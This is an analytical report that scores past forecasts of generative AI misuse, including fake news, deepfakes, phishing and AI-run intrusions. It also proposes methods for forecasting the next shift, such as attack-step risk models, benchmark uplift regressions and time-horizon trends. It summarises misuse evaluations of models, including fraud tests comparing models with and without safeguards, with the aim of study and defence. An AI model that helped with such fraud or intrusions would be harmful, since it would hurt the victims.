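| OpenAI, February 2019 | GPT-2 used for fake news, impersonation and abuse | No date | Ability | Right, but with later models | Too early | Too high for GPT-2 |
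| Solaiman and colleagues, November 2019 | An easy interface lets unskilled people misuse text models | No date | Both | Right | Cannot be scored | No figure |
| Caldwell and colleagues, 2020 | Impersonation is the most worrying AI crime | About 2034 | Both, and harm | Top item right; sexual imagery missing | Still open | No figure |
| NCSC, January 2024 | Most help with phishing, least inside networks | Early 2026 | Ability and resources | Mostly right; underrated toolmaking | Right | Cannot be scored |
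| IWF, 2023–24 | Lifelike synthetic video follows stills | "Soon" | Both | Right | Right | No figure |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Flaw-finding matters most; full automation unlikely | 2027 | Ability and resources | Right about flaws | Probably too slow | No figure |
| Google Cloud, November 2025 | AI becomes the norm; agents automate more steps | End of 2026 | Recent trends | Right about agents; voice cloning unclear | Right | "Norm" undefined |

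Only five of the eight came with a deadline, and only the NCSC attached probabilities.

### Errors of kind

Every forecaster named at least one form of misuse that has since appeared, but this is less impressive than it sounds because most of them predicted familiar crimes done faster. Someone who had predicted in 2018 that AI would be used for every common online crime would have done well too. Brundage and colleagues made at least one less obvious prediction, that people would copy a company's model by sending it inputs and studying the outputs. Anthropic now reports distillation, a closely related technique, among its misuse cases.

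The forecasters did worst with physical attacks. In one of the 2018 scenarios, a robot enters a government ministry, works alongside its cleaning robots until it recognises the minister, and explodes. Eight years later, robots still failed at most real household tasks. Brundage and colleagues had noted that robotics was advancing much more slowly than other parts of AI, but they still gave physical attacks five scenarios. The delegates in 2019 rated attacks with driverless vehicles as highly achievable, although no fully driverless car was on sale and an attacker would have to override the vehicle's safety systems. Neither prediction is clearly refuted, because records of generative AI misuse might leave out an attack by an armed drone, and the 2019 group was looking as far ahead as 2034.

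The most surprising omission is sexual imagery. It isn't among the 2018 scenarios or the 20 crimes counted in *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), the press release for the 2019 exercise. The delegates must have known about it, since deepfakes began as pornography.

Their scoring method would probably have ranked sexual deepfakes low anyway. They rated AI-assisted stalking as low in harm because it targets one person at a time and can't easily be scaled up, and they would presumably have rated a fake nude of a classmate low for the same reason. The score is the smaller of two sums, and a low harm rating reduces one of them, so ease could not have made up for it. The formula also does not include D, the number of people who want to commit the crime. For sexual deepfakes, D turned out to be very large, which is how a single chatbot came to produce thousands of them an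 hour.

### Errors of timing

The early forecasts tended to be premature. People eventually used text models for everything OpenAI had feared in 2019, but they used better models than GPT-2. Brundage and colleagues were about right on impersonation, since news outlets were reporting on cloned voices by 2023. But Google did not find a zero-day exploit it believed AI had helped build until May 2026, more than three years after their forecast's five-year window closed. They had asked what would be technically plausible, which attackers may take years to adopt.

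Some early forecasts can't be checked. Brundage and colleagues cite a survey at the Black Hat security conference in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within a year. The researchers knew of no publicly documented case by February 2018. But they also pointed out that a successful phishing campaign may leave no sign of whether a person or a program wrote the messages, so the forecast could have been right without anyone noticing.

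The timing in the NCSC's January 2024 forecast was good. The first public account of AI carrying out most of an intrusion campaign came in November 2025, and the attackers were a state-sponsored group, as the NCSC had expected. The group also used AI to move through networks, a task where the NCSC had predicted AI would help only minimally. Few of the other attackers whose accounts Anthropic banned used AI this way.

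The NCSC's 2025 assessment probably underestimated how quickly attacks would become automated. On the British government's scale, "unlikely" means a probability of about 25% to 35%, so one automated attack would not prove the NCSC wrong, even if everybody agreed that it was advanced. The NCSC also predicted that skilled people would have to stay involved, and people still chose the targets in the intrusions Anthropic described in 2026.

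A newer forecast already seems to have the same fault. Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, expected that in 18 to 36 months, or late 2027 at the earliest, packaged agent software would let more attackers run multi-step campaigns. Attackers were using the free framework ARTEX by August 2026. ARTEX does much of the same work as the criminal service Koch had in mind, though it is not quite the same thing.

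Forecasts may have gone from too early to too late because long tasks can become feasible quickly. A forecaster who judges by last year's failures will expect them later than they arrive.

### Errors of scale

None of the eight forecasts included a figure for the amount of misuse, so their accuracy on scale is mostly impossible to judge. In 2023 the IWF wondered whether a "trickle" of AI images would become a "flood". In 2025 its analysts found thousands of AI videos, but these were still a small fraction of the criminal videos they assessed, so either word would fit.

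The NCSC said in January 2024 that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks. Its *Annual Review 2024* (2024) reported, in nearly the same words, that criminals were using AI to do this. The NCSC dealt with 430 incidents that year, up from 371, but this 16% rise covers all types of attack, and nobody has worked out how much of it was due to AI.

Google's "norm" is similarly broad. In September 2026, ITPro quoted Google's researchers as saying that all attackers could be assumed to use AI "in some capacity", which would include a hacker who translates one email with a chatbot. Google had better evidence for its prediction about agents. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing attackers who deployed several agents together without close supervision, though the share of attacks this involved is unclear.

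The forecast about fake news is the most likely to have been an overestimate. The delegates in 2019 considered fake news harmful because it might sway votes, and OpenAI had similar fears about GPT-2. Propagandists have since used much better models, but half of the influence operations that OpenAI rated reached hardly anyone.

Google also assesses its own forecast, since it makes the predictions, investigates the attacks and publishes the findings. It sells protection too, and its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) combines news of autonomous attacks with promotion of its AI defence product. The findings may still be correct, but an outside assessment would be more convincing.

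### Whether naming a missing ability helped

The IWF and Solaiman and colleagues each identified what was still missing, and both were right about what would follow. The IWF identified lifelike video, and its analysts found more than a thousand AI videos in the first half of 2025. Solaiman and colleagues identified an easy interface. OpenAI itself began offering one to outside developers seven months later, and the operators of AkiraBot eventually used such a service to write their spam.

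The NCSC was also specific, but it partly misjudged what attackers lacked. It expected sophisticated attacks to require money, expertise and good training data, such as a large collection of malware, and concluded that only highly capable states would get the full benefit in the near term. Most attackers turned out to lack scaffolding, which anyone could download by 2026. That September, SecurityWeek summed up Google's findings as showing that attackers with few resources were gaining the reach of a nation state. The NCSC had allowed for this in 2024, when it called it a "realistic possibility" that data and expertise would matter less as better models spread.

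The NCSC's mistake about data also affected its forecast of toolmaking. It expected AI to give organised criminals only minimal help with malware and exploits, yet more than two-thirds of the accounts in Anthropic's study used Claude to develop tools. Some of those people might have managed nearly as well without it, so heavy use doesn't prove that Claude helped them much, but it is hard to reconcile with a forecast of minimal help.

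Forecasters who started from frightening outcomes did somewhat worse, at least at predicting the kinds of misuse that would occur. They gave prominence to killer robots and weaponised cars and missed sexual imagery, although their first choice, impersonation, was the most common tactic in the news reports that Marchal and colleagues collected. The comparison is also unfair to them, because the 2019 delegates were looking 15 years ahead, while the IWF was predicting the next step in something its analysts had already seen in a crude form, and was right within a year. The IWF also knew from dark web forums that offenders wanted better video. Identifying an ability that AI still lacks probably helps forecasters most when the demand for it is already visible.

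Eight forecasts are too few to settle the matter, and they are not independent. Miles Brundage and Jack Clark worked on both the 2018 report and OpenAI's study of GPT-2. A story about AI-written fake news, probably OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 that month, broke during the 2019 workshop and impressed the delegates. The eight are also forecasts that people remember, and forgotten ones may have been less accurate.

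### When a warning changes the outcome

An accurate warning can look wrong if people act on it. Suppose a forecaster warns of ten harms, each with a 60% chance of occurring if nobody reacts. If the warnings prompt defences that halve the risk, about three of the harms will occur instead of six. The forecaster will seem to have exaggerated, even though she was right about the danger and her warnings helped reduce it.

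One solution is to make the forecast conditional. Brundage and colleagues did this by describing what would happen without adequate defences. The NCSC likewise saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable by 2027 if security measures lagged or stayed the same. Such forecasts are hard to score because it is hard to measure whether defences were adequate or security measures lagged. In 2024 the NCSC also expected AI to help defenders more than attackers. If it was right, forecasts that considered only attackers would tend to be too pessimistic.

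OpenAI's nine-month delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model might have prevented some misuse, but it probably wasn't the main reason so little was observed. Smaller versions were available during those months and another group published a similar model, yet Solaiman and colleagues found no direct misuse on the public forums they monitored. The model was not good enough to be worth the trouble, at least for the unskilled people who could be observed. Governments and sophisticated criminals would have been much harder to detect.

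The announcement did prompt discussion of misuse, which Solaiman and colleagues attributed to the media attention. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and those involved showed little technical understanding and no sign of having the means to act. In terms of the attacker's choice, publicity may have raised D while S stayed near zero. The same publicity would be riskier today because a curious reader can try a new tool within minutes.

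The IWF's warnings seem to have done little to slow the spread of AI video. In 2023 it asked the British government to outlaw guides to making AI abuse images, and search engines to stop listing models known to produce them. In July 2024 such guides were still legal in Britain, and so was making a model to produce the images. Faster action might have deterred some people, but offenders could already run the software on their own computers without anyone seeing.

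A warning can also seem correct because investigators who know about it look for what it predicted. Google's analysts saw the textbook-style comments in the zero-day exploit of May 2026 as a sign of AI, whereas an investigator in 2018 would probably have attributed similar comments to a careful beginner.

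## Methods for forecasting the next shift

Few of those earlier forecasts included a calculation that others could repeat, so when one failed it was hard to tell which assumption was wrong. Newer methods start from numbers, such as expert estimates for each step of an attack, benchmark scores, or the length of tasks models can complete. They all measure ability better than they measure demand.

### Splitting an attack into steps

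Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. For each one they calculated

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The researchers went through the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK and kept those whose failure would stop the attack. They then estimated how likely an attacker is to complete each one, given that he has completed the one before, and multiplied these probabilities to get the attack's overall chance of success.

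They made these estimates for three levels of AI ability. At the baseline, AI gives attackers no real help, and the figures come from crime data, case studies and expert review. The second level matches the best models of autumn 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and 12.5% of BountyBench (tasks built on 40 real software flaws). At the third level, which the researchers call saturated, AI can do every task in both benchmarks.

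Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine assessed only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. Even this required each expert to make about 50 estimates, giving a range and reasons for each, and to complete a second round after the group had discussed its differences. For the full set of nine scenarios, the researchers simulated experts by instructing copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists.

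On the scenario that both groups covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimates implied a much larger rise in total risk, sometimes by more than a factor of ten.

The table shows how expected losses changed between the baseline and the AI of 2025, according to the simulated experts. Skill runs from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the most capable states).

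| Skill | Target | Attack | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data-rich organisations, such as banks and hospitals | Phishing and payment fraud | Rose most |
| 2 | Data-rich organisations | Data theft using bought passwords | Rose |
| 2 | Data-rich organisations | Stealing passwords to sell | Rose |
| 3 | Data-rich organisations | Flooding a service with traffic | Rose |
| 3 | Small companies | Ransomware | Rose |
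| 3 | Large companies | Ransomware | Fell |
| 4 | Small infrastructure sites | Sabotage | Rose |
| 4 | Large infrastructure sites | Sabotage | Rose |
| 5 | Government, defence and communications | Espionage | Fell |

Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the falls. First, in the simulated experts' estimates, the AI of the time would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Second, small reductions compound, so if each of the four factors in the formula falls by 10%, the total falls by 34%.

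The second reason is statistical. For quantities, the researchers calculate the average as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the baseline is most likely 20 attacks a year but could be anything from 10 to 150, for an average of 40. A simulated expert then says that AI raises the most likely number to 22, with a range of 15 to 30. The average drops to about 22, a fall of 45%, even though the expert expected AI to increase attacks. The simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow in this way.

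The falls are therefore weak evidence that AI made skilled attackers worse. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to run most of an espionage campaign. The group probably wouldn't have done this if AI were mostly a hindrance, though that doesn't prove it did better than it would have without AI.

The comparison between small and large companies is more informative. With better AI, the estimated number of ransomware attackers rose for small companies and hardly changed for large ones. This fits the expectation that cheaper attacks make smaller victims worth attacking, but the estimates come from simulated judgement, not records of victims.

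The method's main weakness is the link between benchmarks and crime. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, yet the largest rise was in phishing, which depends on it. Murray and colleagues also left out any response by defenders and assumed that attackers had full use of the AI's abilities. They suggest that a later version could account for safeguards by multiplying by the chance of getting past them. A new kind of attack has no baseline to multiply, and counting harm in dollars leaves out most of the harm of a fake nude. The researchers call their figures illustrative and advise against basing decisions on them. The model may be most useful for helping people who disagree about a risk identify which estimates they disagree about.

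### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Asking experts takes months, and so do trials with human participants. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using trials of older models to predict the uplift from a new one. Their regression has the form

U = β₀ + β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ,

where B₁ to Bₙ are a model's scores on n benchmarks and each β is the change in uplift that goes with one more point on that benchmark. They leave the constant β₀ implicit. It should be close to 1, since a model that scored zero on everything would presumably leave people no better off.

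Suppose earlier trials gave an intercept (β₀) of 1 and a slope of 0.03 per point on a test of writing exploits. A new model that scores 70 would have a predicted uplift of 3.1. The developer would run a new human trial only if the predicted uplift exceeded a threshold set in advance, or as an occasional check.

To estimate the slopes, researchers need benchmark scores for many older models and the measured uplift each one gave similar people on the same task. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three groups in every trial: people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. Testing the model alone shows whether the person added anything or just passed on its answer. Researchers need many models because, with only three models and two benchmarks, the equation fits any data perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that it will predict a fourth model's uplift.

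Very little of this data exists. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine evaluations of harmful tasks. Four don't disclose how many people took part, and only one shares its data. Eight concern chemical, biological or similar weapons, one concerns hacking, and none concerns fraud or fake images. The results are also noisy. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reports an uplift of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire bioweapons, but a later Anthropic study found 1.5 for the same model and kind of task.

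Researchers can't ask volunteers to commit real crimes, so they must use harmless tasks that resemble them. Vaccaro and colleagues want evidence that results on the harmless task predict results on the harmful one. The minimum correlation they suggest in their appendix is only 0.25, so the harmless task could explain as little as 6% of the variation in results on the harmful one.

A pilot by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, shows what a suitable trial might look like. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But nobody worked without AI, so the pilot compares only the two models and can't provide a value for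 U.

A benchmark also cannot distinguish between models that reach its maximum score. In the example above, every model that scores 100 gets a predicted uplift of 4, however much more a later model helps. Misuse depends on demand and on the labour that AI saves, as well as on uplift.

### Extending the trend in task length

The length of task a model can handle has no fixed maximum, because testers can always add longer tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. Testers time experts on each task, have the model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve to show how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length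 at which the curve crosses 50%.

In March 2025 the longest horizons were about 50 minutes and had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe the abilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Suppose that the horizon was 27 hours in mid-November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months. After t months it would be

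H = 27 × 2^(t/3.6) hours.

Going from 27 to 108 hours takes two doublings, or 7.2 months, which points to late June 2027. With the older doubling time of seven months, it would take until January 2028.

The doubling time is more certain than the starting horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the example, an error of that size would put the starting horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours and shift the June date by about four months. Human times for the longest tasks are often estimated rather than measured. When METR (2026) enlarged its test in January, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

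Equal proportional increases in AI time horizons may not be equally difficult, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Both the forecasts and the measurements used to check them are uncertain. In January 2026, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. A model reached roughly 12 hours in February, and Cotra (2026) called the prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But the confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its true horizon could already have been above 24 hours or still far below it.

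### Why a longer horizon does not date a crime wave

Even a perfect forecast of the horizon would be little help in predicting when a particular crime will spread. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, unlike deceiving a lonely person for three months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, which takes judgement, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful.

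Real work is messier than benchmarks, even within software. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months if each takes 3.6 months. Naam also finds that the gap is growing. An attacker inside an unfamiliar network probably faces conditions closer to real work than to a benchmark.

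A 50% success rate is also low for some crimes and far higher than others need. A fraudster on a live call may get only one chance, while the intrusion in the earlier illustration became profitable when its weakest step worked 3% of the time. Retrying doesn't help an attacker whose task the model always fails. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

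Finally, the horizon describes the best public models, which may refuse harmful requests, and it doesn't measure how many people want to make them. A shorter doubling time is a good reason to test long computer intrusions more often, but not to expect more romance scams by a particular month.

### General progress and particular abilities

A model's overall progress is easier to predict than any one of its abilities. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model's average error in predicting text fell smoothly as developers added data, computing power and parameters, but that particular skills could appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, while a version with 13 billion managed 8% and one with 175 billion managed 80%. The paper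 compares this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day.

Some of the abruptness may come from scoring only the finished answer. If a sum has three digits and a model gets each one right independently, success rates of 1%, 8% and 80% on the whole sum correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. Anyone tracking single digits would have seen the change coming earlier. The same should hold for a crime with several steps, which is a reason to test the model's weakest step separately.

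However, testers can track only the abilities they have thought of. Ganguli and colleagues describe a fantasy game built on GPT-3 whose players found they could steer it to any subject, which let them use all of GPT-3's abilities.

Later work suggests that AI abilities improve faster on tasks whose answers a computer can easily check. Developers can train models on these tasks by trial and reward. The research group Epoch AI found faster recent progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. By this reasoning, models should get better at finding software flaws sooner than at winning a stranger's trust, because a computer can test whether a program breaks.

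Models can also gain harmful abilities that nobody was aiming for. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites a suggestion by Britain's AI Security Institute that hacking skill may be a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, general progress gives some warning of misuse for hacking, but probably less for crimes that have little in common with programming.

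### A combined procedure

A forecaster can combine these methods, starting with a list of outcomes that people already want, drawn from complaint figures, forum requests and offers of payment. Starting with demand should prevent the mistake of the 2019 workshop, which overlooked sexual deepfakes.

The next task is to split each outcome into steps, as Murray and colleagues do, and look for the bottleneck. The bottleneck for cyberattacks was fairly clear in October 2025, when the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that models still had significant weaknesses in carrying out full attacks without human guidance. If the existing method already works well at every step, there may be no bottleneck for AI to remove, and a better model will mostly save labour.

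The forecaster then needs a test of the bottleneck step alone, run on every major new model with its safeguards on and off. The adoption formula helps set the pass mark, which is the success rate at which the crime would become profitable.

A model can pass a laboratory test before criminals have access to its abilities, so the forecaster also has to estimate the delay to wide access. In April 2026, the month when Anthropic unveiled the restricted Claude Mythos, the AI Security Institute published hacking tests of another developer's model. That model scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos, and completed the same 32-step simulated intrusion in 2 of 10 attempts. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* concludes that restricting one model delays particular exploits more than it delays access to the general ability.

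About three months after Mythos, an open-weight model could sometimes complete a simulated network intrusion. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes British and American government tests of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July. Kimi K3 completed the intrusion once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, and the simulated network was weakly defended. For abuse videos, the rise became visible within about six months of the release of capable open-weight models. Adding the two delays gives roughly nine months from the first capable model to a visible rise in misuse, but two cases from different fields are too few for a reliable estimate.

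The last task is to write down, before a model passes the test, what would show the forecast was wrong. This should include a number, a date, a data source and a probability. Naming a similar crime that the new ability should not affect also helps, since a rise in both crimes would point to better reporting or greater demand.

### Fake managers on live calls

In one type of fraud, for example, a criminal poses as a company's manager to redirect a payment. Complaints to the FBI about business email compromise show clear criminal demand for this fraud, although only about 0.5% of those complaints in 2025 mentioned AI.

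To find the bottleneck, a forecaster could start with the stages of a fraud. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) divides them into planning, research on the target, falsification, engagement with the victim, evasion and scaling. The study tested 14 text models on three crimes, including impersonating an executive. In 88.5% of 20,088 evaluations, the model refused, gave no response or offered only generic information. In 5.6%, it produced ready-to-use material or better, but models without safeguards did so in 22.5% of their evaluations.

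Engagement is more likely than writing to be what holds this fraud back, since criminals already write well enough to commit it by email. On a live video call, an imitation must answer unexpected questions immediately, with the right face and voice. The text tests can't measure this because Mai and colleagues fixed every prompt in advance.

A suitable test would use companies whose staff had agreed to take part. Some calls would come from the real manager and some from an imitation, each with a harmless pretend request. The forecaster might treat the bottleneck as gone once staff accept the imitation's requests at least half as often as the manager's. This standard is stricter than a spammer would need because each failed call may alert the company.

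The forecast could then be that AI-related complaints will make up at least 2% of complaints about business email compromise in 2028. At the 2025 volume, that would be about 495 complaints, compared with 135 that year. Investment fraud can serve as the comparison, because it often relies on recorded videos, which criminals can already make with AI. If its AI-related share also nearly quadruples, victims have probably become better at recognising AI or more willing to mention it.

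Suppose the forecaster sees a 70% chance that some model passes the test by June 2027, an 80% chance that criminals can then easily get a similar tool by the end of that year, and a 40% chance that enough of them prefer it to email. Multiplying these gives a 22% chance that the share reaches 2%. In this invented example, the chance rises only to 32% if a model passes the test, and to 40% once the tool is easy to get, so a successful demonstration alone should not make anyone confident of a wave of fraud. The greatest doubt is whether enough criminals would prefer the tool to email, and the forecaster could reduce it by watching whether forum users start to ask or pay for live imitation tools.

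The FBI's figures for 2028 will not appear until 2029, so monthly counts from banks would be a better early sign. The forecaster should also record how many companies confirm payment requests by calling the manager back on a known number. If most companies start to do this, complaints may stay low even though the imitations are convincing. Without that record, a successful defence would look like a mistaken forecast.
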